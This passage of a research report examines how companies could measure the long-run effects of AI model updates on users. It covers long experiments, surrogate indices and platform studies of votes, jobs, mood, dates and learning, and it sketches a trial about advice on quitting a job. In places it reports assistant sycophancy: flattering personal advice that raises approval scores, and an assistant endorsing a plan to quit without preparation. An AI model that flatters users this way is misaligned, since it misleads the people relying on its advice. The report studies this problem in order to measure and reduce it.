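The scores are most likely to be merely noisy in programming and other technical work. A programmer can run the code and switch tools if it keeps failing, so the revealed-preference argument is most likely to hold there. *Who's in Charge?* also found far fewer worrying exchanges about software than about relationships, where the rate was about 8%. But this is mostly an inference from how the work is done, because none of these trials followed programmers. The trials also did not test whether people got better results from the medical, legal or financial answers they preferred.

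A score pooled over all these uses can rise even when outcomes get worse for people in one of them. If an update improves code and also makes personal advice more flattering, both changes raise the thumbs-up rate. Splitting the rate by topic wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rate would rise for both topics. The company would need a separate measure of how the people who asked for advice fared afterwards.

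## Running tests for longer and predicting long-run effects

Online platforms have long worried that a test of a week or two can mislead them. They run some tests for months or years, and for the rest they use early results to predict later ones. A company could apply both methods to an assistant, but platforms developed them mainly to learn how much people will use a product later and how much money it will earn.

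Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop whose standard example was using a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a feed's ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. They note that changing a chatbot's model or system prompt may pose a similar problem. Workshop participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business results, which they usually review every quarter or year.

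*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier workshop with seven platforms. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, but they judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months by comparing users who received its changes with a holdout group that did not. Both comparisons use similar metrics, such as views, daily users and scores for content quality. Two platforms also surveyed users about their satisfaction with the product, but most ranking changes affected the answers too little to detect.

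At least seven of the platforms at the later workshop run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. During such a test, engineers have to maintain the old version and the holdout users go without an improvement, so platforms tend to reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes.

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

A novelty effect is a response to the newness of a change, and it fades as people get used to the change. When Pinterest introduced badges, the small alert markers on an app's icon, its daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Assistants probably produce novelty effects too. In the trial of friendlier chatbots described earlier, people found the friendlier versions more engaging than the others, but the gap shrank by more than half over a month. Most workshop participants considered novelty effects common,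 but they disagreed about how often these would change a launch decision. One platform ignores the first few days of every test.

Effects on retention often grow instead, since habits take time to change. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users has a half-life of about a month, meaning that it takes a month to reach half its final size. Google found that the effects of showing more or fewer ads follow a simple exponential curve. If the same is true of ranking changes, then after t days the effect has reached

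1 − 2^(−t/30)

of its final size. That is 15% after one week, 28% after two weeks and 75% after two months. To detect the effect within a week, a company would need about 45 times as many users as it would need to detect the final effect.

A short test also overrepresents frequent users. Somebody who opens an assistant on one day a month has less than a one-in-four chance of appearing in a one-week test. Subscriptions add a delay, because a dissatisfied customer may not cancel until the next renewal date.

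Pandora, a music streaming service, has measured how much a short test can understate an effect. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested, according to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). With only a month-long test, Pandora would have underestimated how much its ads reduced listening, and might have played too many.

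*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of ads on listening took over a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. The right length for a test therefore depends on the metric as well as the product.

### How often the direction changes

A company choosing between two versions needs to know the direction of an effect, but may not need an accurate estimate of its size. Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely reverse direction over time, and that the public literature overstates how often they do because reversals make interesting results. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction had become a significant effect in the other.

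Netflix has published a more systematic check. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 test arms from 200 tests of the company's personalization algorithms. For each user, they predicted the average daily value of a metric over 63 days from its values on the first 14 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄,

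where Y₁ is the value on day 1 and so on. They learned the weights β from the same users' behavior before the test, or from a similar test. Practitioners call this an autosurrogate, because the early values of a metric stand in for its own later value. The two-week prediction and the two-month measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. About 79% of the two-month measurements showed no significant difference, so a rule that always answered "no difference" would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. The method identified only 65% of the arms that were significantly better at two months, though 79% of the arms it picked as winners were significantly better at that point. Most reassuringly, it never picked an arm that was significantly worse.

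Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would still gain from shorter tests. By cutting a test from two months to two weeks, the company could run up to four times as many tests, and it would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the winners it misses. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones. The argument is weaker for an assistant if each candidate version is expensive to train.

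Two months is also too short to detect some of the reversals that platforms have found:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality controls in ranking | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the holdout's after three months |

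In each case, a company that judged the change by early use would have picked the version that people later used less. In the test with fewer quality controls, the biggest effect came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads.

Nobody knows what share of changes would have effects that reverse if platforms tested them for long enough. Teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large, and they reserve long holdouts for unusually important changes, so tests that run for a year are not representative. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

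### Why reversals gather around quality

Readers click on clickbait before they find out what is behind the headline. Their disappointment reduces use more slowly, as they learn to expect less from the feed and open it less often. Similarly, when an app sends fewer notifications, it immediately loses the visits that the extra ones prompted, but users need time to learn that the remaining ones are worth opening.

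So a change can have an immediate effect in one direction and a learned effect in the other. Suppose that lowering quality raises use by 0.4% at once but eventually costs 1% through lost trust, and that this loss has a half-life of six months. After t months, the total effect in percentage terms is

0.4 − 1.0 × (1 − 2^(−t/6)).

This is +0.29% after one month, zero after about four and a half months, and −0.54% after two years.

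Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that higher-quality content had lower predicted engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the company's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

In the experiment most relevant to assistants, researchers deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A worse assistant could similarly get more messages in its first week, as people rephrase their questions, but fewer visits later. This seems most likely in programming, where people soon discover that an answer was wrong.

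Other kinds of advice may produce no reversal. Someone who follows bad advice about a lease may blame the landlord for the result. A longer test can reveal such harm only if people eventually notice it, connect it with the assistant and use the assistant less.

### Combining early metrics into a prediction

Workshop participants found autosurrogates, which are early versions of the long-run outcome itself, hard to beat, but some outcomes have no useful early version. A one-week test can't measure whether people use a product at least once a month, and few people book a trip in any given week. In these cases, a company can combine several proxy metrics into a surrogate index, using the method that *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out.

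Let Y be the long-run outcome, such as whether somebody still subscribes after six months. Let S be the early metrics and X what the company knew about the person before the test. The company already knows Y for its past users, so it can use their records to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average later outcome of people with early metrics s and background x. It then calculates this prediction for everyone in the new test. If it assigned people to arms completely at random, the predicted long-run effect is

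average μ(S, X) in the test arm − average μ(S, X) in the control arm.

The method relies on random assignment, which an A/B test provides, and on two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the company knows a person's early metrics and background, knowing which version they were given would not improve its prediction of the later outcome. A new version must therefore affect the later outcome only through the early metrics. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), for example, assumes that discounts affect subscribers' later retention and revenue only through intermediate results such as how much they read or watch. Comparability means that the relationship between early metrics and later outcomes is the same for past users as for people in the new test.

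The company cannot test these assumptions with the data that go into the index. It knows the later outcomes of past users but not what they would have been under the new version, and it doesn't yet know the later outcomes of users in the new test.

An invented example shows how the prediction can get the sign wrong. Suppose 80% of subscribers are regulars, who use an assistant on 10 days in two weeks, and 90% of them still subscribe six months later. The other 20% are occasional users, who use it on 4 days, and 60% of them still subscribe. The company records only the days of use, and past data give it the formula

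predicted retention = 40% + 5% × days of use,

which fits both groups exactly. A new version then encourages regulars to use the assistant one day more, which doesn't affect whether they stay. But it annoys occasional users, who use it one day less and become more likely to cancel.

| | Regulars | Occasional users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use, control | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Days of use, test | 11 | 3 | 9.4 |
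| Actual retention, control | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Predicted retention, test | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Actual retention, test | 90% | 50% | 82% |

The index predicts that retention will rise by 3 points, but retention falls by 2. In the past data, people who used the assistant more were more likely to stay, but only because they were regulars, and making a regular use it more does not make them stay.

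Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe the same pattern for streaming subscriptions. They say a more common problem is that people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so an index that doesn't account for free time will exaggerate how much extra viewing improves retention. When checked against Pandora's long experiment, methods that rely on observed behavior instead of random assignment often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

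### Making the prediction more reliable

In the example, the company could have avoided the error by recording who was a regular before the test and making separate predictions for the two groups. Adding more early metrics can also help. Athey and colleagues consider a company that uses clicks on ads to predict purchases. If its past ads were informative, the ones with more clicks also led to more purchases, but a clickbait ad could bring many clicks and no extra purchases. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. For an assistant, predictions based on messages per user could be wrong in the same way if a new version gets extra messages by ending every answer with a question.

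Companies can also learn the relationship from past experiments. Bibaut and colleagues look for a prediction h(S) that satisfies

E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0,

where A identifies the treatment in each past experiment. In other words, the average prediction must equal the average later outcome for every treatment. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so differences between treatments do not come from users' free time. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also addresses hidden traits of this kind.

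Past experiments can also make an early metric seem more predictive than it is. If an arm happens to contain keener users, it will look better on both the early metric and the later outcome, so even a collection of tests of identical versions would seem to show that one predicts the other. A company can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two halves, then measuring the effect on the early metric in one half and the effect on the later outcome in the other.

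The bigger difficulty is finding enough suitable experiments. Without further assumptions, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early metrics, and many organizations have too few. Netflix is an exception. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy metric with its existing one. The company adopted the new metric and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

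*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 experiments from DoorDash, a delivery company, to examine the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. If both held and the relationships were linear, the effect of a change would follow the same trend over time as the metric itself. The two trends differed, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The paper's alternative method predicts the effect on day 55 directly from the daily effects in the first 20 days, using past experiments in which the early effects followed a similar pattern. It was more accurate than two methods based on the level of the metric in each arm, but the researchers lacked the individual data needed to compare it with the standard surrogate index.

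Even a well-tested index can stop predicting long-run effects once teams start to optimize for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds from past tests that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. A team then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises 7-day engagement without the usual increase at 60 days. The same could happen with AI assistants, especially if a company also trains the model on the early metrics.

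A surrogate index can also make a company overconfident. Its confidence intervals are often much narrower than those from measuring the long-run outcome directly, but they don't account for the chance that the index's assumptions are false. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate an index without running some long experiments.

### What is different about model versions

Keeping an old model as a control is harder than keeping an old page layout, because the company has to keep running and maintaining a second model. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) says that platforms serving businesses often can't do this, partly because of the cost and partly because customers would get inconsistent products. When a company upgrades everyone at once, it loses its control group and can't separate the model's effect from the effect of launch publicity.

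The new version rarely stays the same for long either. If a holdout group kept January's version until July, it would be compared with people who had used several models and system prompts. The difference would measure the combined effect of all the updates, so a harmful update could go unnoticed among several good ones. Cursor, which can retrain its coding model several times a day, could go through hundreds of versions in six months. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments among the unsolved problems of long experiments. They also note that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early metrics are measured, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

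Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a way to study the effect of model quality without a control group. It uses the fact that a version is better at some tasks than others. For each user i, the company calculates

Qᵢ = Σ wᵢ꜀ × q꜀,

where wᵢ꜀ is the share of the user's requests that belong to task category c, and q꜀ is human raters' score for the version in that category. The company fixes each user's shares from several weeks of earlier use, in case people turn to the tasks at which the new version is best. It then subtracts the average Q of everyone on the same version.

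In Tribbia's simulated data, for example, the final version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their requests on coding and 20% on writing has a Q of 4.28, while someone with the opposite mix has 3.90. If half the users are of each type, the average is 4.09, so the coders are about 0.19 above it and the writers about 0.19 below. The method then estimates whether people with a higher Q are active on more days, after adjusting for the version, the week, subscription type and their earlier activity.

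This removes the effect of anything that influences everyone on a version equally, such as a general advertising campaign, but not of anything that affects coders and writers differently, such as a busy season at software companies or a rival's new coding tool. Tribbia acknowledges that the method would fail if the groups' use were changing at different rates for reasons unrelated to quality. Raising the scores for all tasks by the same amount would leave each user's distance from the average unchanged. The comparison therefore depends on differences between people who do different tasks, not only on how much the new version has improved.

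So far, Tribbia has tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, 26 weeks and three versions. The true effect on active days was 1.0, measured in log-odds, and the method's estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.88. Correcting for noise in the task shares raised the estimate to 1.02. The method was less accurate for the chance that a user leaves. It estimated −0.82 when the true value was −0.60, and the correction moved the estimate further away, to −0.95, though both confidence intervals included the true value. Because Tribbia designed the simulation to satisfy the main assumption, the test shows that the method can work when coders and writers are comparable, but it doesn't show whether real coders and writers are comparable.

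Tribbia applies the method only to measures of engagement, such as active days and session length. The surrogate index can also predict outcomes outside a product. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job training program in California, using participants' first six quarters to estimate effects on employment over nine years. The estimates were close to the measured effects, and their standard errors were 35% smaller than those from direct measurement. The researchers could do this because they had long-run employment records for people at other sites and could learn from them how early results relate to later ones.

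Assistant companies have that kind of record for subscriptions and return visits, but their usage logs don't usually record whether a tenant won a dispute or a patient recovered. Even a perfect forecast of retention would not reveal these outcomes, because people can keep returning to a product that has become worse for them, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

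## Platform experiments that measured results outside the platform

Athey and colleagues could follow trainees for nine years because employment records existed for them. Some large platforms have done something similar in their own experiments, randomly changing what people saw and then using a public register, users' own profiles or a survey to find out what those people did or felt off the platform.

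### Votes

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that Facebook ran on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their news feed, with a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 users got the same reminder without the pictures, and about 613,000 got no reminder.

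The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voter records, which show who voted but not for whom. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the reminder with pictures than among those who got none. The reminder without pictures had an estimated effect of zero.

Clicks alone would have made the reminders look more effective. About 18% of the people who got the reminder without pictures clicked "I Voted", even though their turnout matched the control group's. Adding the pictures raised clicks by 2.08 percentage points, about five times as much as it raised turnout. Clicking was public, so some of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway and wanted their friends to know.

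Even with 61 million users, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. This is mainly because Facebook left only 1% of users without a reminder. If it had split the matched users evenly between the two groups, the standard error would have been about a fifth as large. But in *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

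The reminder also seems to have influenced people's friends. Bond and colleagues estimate that it produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. The second figure is uncertain because the effect per close friend (0.224 points) was only a little larger than chance alone could produce (up to 0.174). An assistant's advice can also affect people who never use it, such as a brother the user is quarreling with. Facebook could look for such effects because it knew who was friends with whom, but an assistant company usually doesn't know who the affected people are.

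The voter register was a good source of data. The researchers failed to match many users to it because of nicknames and typing errors, but the reminder could not have caused these failures, so they did not bias the comparison.

### Jobs

LinkedIn, the professional network, has measured help in finding work, which many people also want from an assistant. In 2015 and 2019, it randomly gave users different versions of the algorithm behind People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions led people to add more close contacts, and others more distant ones. The experiments involved 20 million people over five years, during which they took 600,000 new jobs, according to Stanford University (2022).

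LinkedIn could track people's jobs without surveying them because they list their jobs on their profiles. The researchers credited a new job to a connection if the two people had been connected for at least a year before one joined the other's company, and the other had already been working there at least a year earlier. When the researchers compared industries using the 2019 experiments, too little time had passed to count such jobs, so they counted job applications over three months instead.

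A further difficulty is that people who are about to look for work tend to add contacts anyway. The researchers therefore used only the differences in connections that random assignment had produced. With two arms, the calculation would be

effect per extra connection = difference in new jobs per person ÷ difference in new connections per person.

Suppose one version leads people to add half a connection more on average, and one more person in a thousand finds a job. Each extra connection then accounts for 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 jobs, or two jobs per thousand connections. The real effects were also no more than a few jobs per thousand connections.

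Moderately distant contacts helped the most. The chance that a new contact led to a job rose with the number of connections the two people had in common, up to about ten, and then fell. A simple correlation in the same data would have suggested that close contacts were the most useful.

This calculation assumes that a version affected jobs only through the connections people made. That is plausible here because the experiments left LinkedIn's job recommendations and job search unchanged. The assumption would be much less plausible for an assistant, since a new model version can change the tone, accuracy and length of answers at once.

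LinkedIn profiles are a less reliable record than a voter register because people choose when to update them. A version that brought people back to the site more often could increase the number of recorded jobs without helping anyone find work. The versions in these experiments had little effect on how much people posted, commented or sent messages, so this probably did not distort the results much. An assistant company that learned about later outcomes from users' conversations would have the same problem, because it would hear more from people who kept using the assistant.

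### Emotional state

Registers don't record how people feel, so researchers have to ask. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to ask users how they felt before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

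The researchers randomly chose 27% of the participants and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone went through the same process of deactivating an account. NORC, a survey organization, asked participants before and after how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations on a combined scale, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result is not after correcting for the many outcomes in the study. The average effect was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

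This is a small effect for five extra weeks without the platform. Switching between two versions of an assistant is a much smaller change than giving up a product, so the effect on general mood would probably be smaller too, and detecting it would take a much larger study.

Parts of the study were possible because Meta could place invitations at the top of people's feeds, deactivate accounts and check who logged back in. About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones. Other apps took up all the time people saved by leaving Instagram and about three quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook. The study therefore mostly compares these platforms with other apps rather than with time away from the phone.

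The survey was a weaker part of the study. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and participants were more liberal and more civically active than users in general. People in the six-week group were also about two percentage points more likely to finish the final survey. Allcott and colleagues found little sign that this affected the results, but uneven completion can bias any self-reported outcome.

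They also applied standard non-experimental methods to their data and got biased estimates, some too high and some too low. This is another reason to be cautious about correlations like the one between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness.

### Dates and home visits

Everything else happening in a person's life affects their answers to general questions about mood. The dating app Hinge asks about one event instead. A few days after two people exchange phone numbers in the app, it asks both whether they went on a date. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, it also asks whether the date was the type of person they would like to see again, and uses the answers to recommend people.

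Hinge uses the exchange of phone numbers to decide whom to ask and roughly when. Its founder, Justin McLeod, told VentureBeat in 2018 that before the feature existed, Hinge knew who had matched but not whether they ever met. According to the article, *Hinge now wants to know how your date went*, Hinge tried asking more detailed questions but dropped them because the answers were always much the same.

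Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. People who had a good time may be more willing to answer, so these percentages are a poor measure of dates in general. They would still be useful for comparing two versions of the recommendation algorithm, as long as similar people answered under both versions.

Hinge has the data for such a comparison, but the results it publishes are mostly about activity in the app. *Tinder Transformation Advances, Hinge Grows Revenue 25% Year-Over-Year* (2025), from Hinge's owner Match Group, credits a new Hinge algorithm with a 15% increase in matches and exchanges of contact details. On a call with investors, Match Group (2025) said the app's guiding aim was to help people go on great dates, but it called a new feature a clear win because the feature had produced about 10% more likes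 with comments during a test. Hinge may use dates to judge its tests internally, but it hasn't published any such results.

People who want to meet often have to swap contact details, so that step is at least close to the outcome. Tinder, another Match Group app, uses an earlier step. It now ranks profiles by the chance that two people will have a conversation of at least six exchanges, according to DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations*. It previously balanced likes, retention and revenue.

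QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing company, has run a similar test on an actual assistant, Concierge, which helps people search for a home by chatting and can book a visit. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes a new version in which a language model scores each available home against what the user asked for, and the assistant shows the top five. From April 7 to May 8, 2026, QuintoAndar randomly gave half of users this version and the other half the old ranking.

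Users with the new version clicked on homes 5.3% more often and scheduled 4.8% more visits through the chat. Both increases were statistically significant, although the new version took an average of 4.2 seconds longer to respond. In this test, clicks were a reasonable guide to what people did next. An offline comparison was less informative about the size of the improvement. Another language model preferred the new ranking in 95% of 3,944 searches, which could suggest a far bigger difference than a 4.8% rise in scheduled visits.

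A scheduled visit is only a step toward renting or buying a home. People may not turn up, and some of the extra bookings may have replaced ones they would have made elsewhere on the site. A better assistant could even reduce the number of visits by helping people find the right home on the first try. QuintoAndar handles rentals and sales online, so it could probably also count signed leases, but Ntimane and Cunha don't report any. Leases would be a better measure, but they are rarer than visits and take longer, so the test would need more users and more time.

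### What students learn

Learning platforms can measure results more easily because they can teach and test students in the same place. About 500,000 students use ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, according to the US government's Institute of Education Sciences. Researchers can randomly assign these students to different teaching content. *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments* combines 50 such experiments involving 30,408 students.

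In a typical experiment, students complete a problem set by answering three questions in a row correctly. E-TRIALS's *Resources and contact information to get started developing an RCT* explains that researchers can also add a test before and after the problem set. *Precise Unbiased Estimation in Randomized Experiments using Auxiliary Observational Data* (2021) examines 33 experiments whose data included whether each student completed the set. Completion is a closer measure of learning than minutes or clicks, because students have to get the answers right. But they may have forgotten the method a month later, which only a delayed test would show.

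Records of past students can make these experiments more precise. Researchers train a model on earlier students' activity logs to predict how each new participant would do, then adjust the results for that prediction. This removes some of the variation unrelated to the teaching method. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to more than 250 comparisons on ASSISTments. On average, it improved precision about as much as adding 20% more students would. Assistant companies also have long records of past use, so they could do the same if those records helped predict the outcome.

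The measured effect of an AI assistant on students can depend heavily on when they are tested. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave a random subset of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. These students did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam without GPT-4. A company that scored this trial by correct answers during practice would have concluded that GPT-4 helped students learn. In three experiments from 2026, Liu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful once they had to work without it.

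The same caution applies to a trial that Bocconi University ran with OpenAI. The university reports that 1,053 first-year students had to suggest ways to promote its merchandise store. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students with access to ChatGPT scored almost one point higher on a five-point scale. The graders judged work that students had produced with ChatGPT's help, so the result shows that it improved the work, not that students could later do better without it. The quality of a marketing plan may be what matters to somebody writing one at work, but for a student it matters less than what they learned by writing it.

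OpenAI has also used students' exam scores to compare versions of ChatGPT. The company's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, which instructs ChatGPT to guide students through a problem instead of just answering it. OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 college students to one of two versions of study mode or to a control group that used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students had a study session of about 40 minutes before each of two exams.

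In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. These are early results, and exams taken soon after studying can't show whether the gains last.

This trial resembles an ordinary A/B test of two system prompts, except that it measured exam results. OpenAI compared each version of study mode with the control group but did not report which version was better. The trial was probably too small to tell. With about 100 students in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a change in instructions.

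OpenAI has since developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. Automated classifiers find the parts of conversations where someone is trying to learn, and automated graders then rate whether the learner succeeded and how well ChatGPT taught. Other graders track changes in the same learner over time, for example in persistence. The suite also includes standardized tests of skills such as memory and critical thinking, and can use exam scores and attendance records from schools.

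OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes this as a randomized trial that combines students' chat logs with standardized tests.

Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses skepticism about a company inventing a new measure to show that its own product works. This objection is strongest for the automated graders, because a conversation can look like good teaching without improving the student's mathematics. It applies less to exams that schools set and mark themselves. The Estonian trial could help settle this by testing whether students whose conversations get high grades also do better on the independent tests. As with any proxy metric, though, it would be more useful to test whether a change to ChatGPT that raises the conversation grades also raises the test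 scores.

### Which uses of an assistant have a countable result

A vote, a new job and an exam score are much easier to study than most of what people ask an assistant about. People largely agree on what counts as a vote or a job, and whether getting one is a success. Somebody records the result, usually within weeks or months, and researchers can link that record to the version each person was given. Some uses of an assistant also have results like this:

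| Use of the assistant | Possible result | Who would know | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | The code works and stays in use | Code editor or employer | Hours to weeks |
| Studying for an exam | Score without the assistant | School or learning platform | Days to months |
| Looking for a home | Signed lease | Housing platform or landlord | Weeks to months |
| Looking for work | New job | Employer, tax authority or professional network | Months |
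| Dealing with a debt | Debt repaid | Lender or credit agency | Months to years |
| Understanding a symptom | Correct diagnosis, recovery | Doctor, sometimes only the patient | Days to years |
| Mending a quarrel | No agreed result | The people involved | Unknown |

Companies that make programming assistants often have a record of the result, as Cursor does when it measures whether edits stay in the code. Companies with specialized assistants can have one too, as QuintoAndar does when its assistant books a visit. Makers of general assistants may gain more of these records as their assistants begin to book appointments and submit forms for people. But a company that knows its assistant submitted a benefit application may still not know whether the person got the money.

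Good records of people's jobs, debts and health often exist, but banks, clinics or public authorities have them rather than the assistant's developer. These outcomes also have many other influences. Whether someone repays a debt depends on their income, their rent and whether their car breaks down, so a better answer from the assistant might change the result for only a few people in a thousand. Facebook's experiment could detect an effect that small because it had millions of matched records.

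Personal advice is harder to evaluate because even a complete record of what happened to users later would not show which version gave better advice. Of two people who ask whether to leave their partners, one may be right to leave and the other to stay. If a company counted every reconciliation as a success, it would favor a version that sent people back to violent partners.

The company could instead ask people weeks later whether they are glad they followed the advice, but this would miss mistakes they never recognize, like most of the false beliefs in *Who's in Charge?* It could also ask about their general well-being, as Luettgau and colleagues did. This avoids deciding what each person should have done, but a single piece of advice may affect general well-being too little to detect even in a large survey.

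## How an assistant test could measure later outcomes

Whether to quit a job is a good test case because people ask assistants about their careers and the result matters to them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a large sample of conversations asked for personal guidance, and 26% of these concerned careers. One of its examples of sycophancy is an assistant telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A company could test whether people do better in the long run if the assistant challenges such plans more readily. No company appears to have published a test like this, but researchers have carried out most of the steps separately.

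Challenging users more wouldn't necessarily help them. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could flip a virtual coin, and 2,186 of the tosses were about quitting a job. For important decisions like this, people whose toss came up for a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than people whose toss came up for no change. The participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness. But if people who are torn tend to be too cautious, an assistant that argued against every resignation would do harm.

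### Setting up the arms

Both arms should use the same model and differ in one instruction. In the control arm, the assistant responds as it does now. In the test arm, the system prompt adds an instruction to ask about savings, other offers and how long a job search might take, and to state the strongest objection to the user's plan before helping with it. The instruction should apply to plans to stay in a job as well as plans to leave one, because otherwise the company would be testing advice against quitting.

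Instructions don't always produce the intended behavior. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, they ran the neutral version's answers through the model a second time to remove leftover praise. For the challenging version, they added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning. They then used offline tests, an automated judge and participants' ratings to confirm that the versions differed. A company should also check that its versions differ before it starts a test. If the assistant raises a serious objection in 30% of control conversations and 33% of test conversations, there is little point in waiting six months for results.

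The company also needs a rule for whose results to count, and the assistant's version must not affect who meets it. A good rule uses only the user's first message about quitting, which a classifier reads before the assistant replies. If the company instead counted everyone who discussed quitting at length, the arms would end up with different kinds of people, because a challenged user may drop the subject after one reply while a flattered one keeps discussing it. Meta's depth metric has the same flaw.

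Even that message can depend on the version if the user has already spent weeks with it, because people may bring harder questions to an assistant that has helped them. The company can avoid this by giving everyone the same version until they send an eligible message, then randomly assigning them to a version.

The classifier doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses half of the eligible messages, it misses them equally in both arms, so the sample is smaller but the result isn't biased. False positives, such as a novelist's question about whether a character should resign, make the measured effect smaller. Anthropic limited its category to people asking what they should do in their personal lives, and excluded requests for general information.

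From then on, each user stays in the same arm in every conversation and on every device, because someone who asks about quitting a job in March may come back in April for help with a resignation letter and in June for interview practice.

### Choosing the outcome and the date

The company needs an outcome that makes sense both for people who leave and for people who stay, because quitting a job or leaving a partner can't itself count as success or failure. It could ask users whether they are better off than on the day they consulted the assistant. Levitt asked coin flippers this question after six months. At two months, he asked whether they had made the correct decision and would make it again.

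In Levitt's two-month survey, the correlation between people's happiness and their belief that they had decided correctly was only 0.18, so two reasonable outcomes could favor different versions of the assistant. If the company chose between them after seeing the results, it could pick whichever favored the version it wanted to launch. It should therefore name one main outcome in advance and treat others, such as weeks spent looking for work, as secondary.

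The measurement date matters just as much. Many people are still looking for work two months after resigning, so a version that led more people to quit might look worse then than it would after a year. The company should count the days from the first eligible message, not from the resignation, because people who stay have no resignation date and a version that persuades people to wait before quitting would also delay their measurement.

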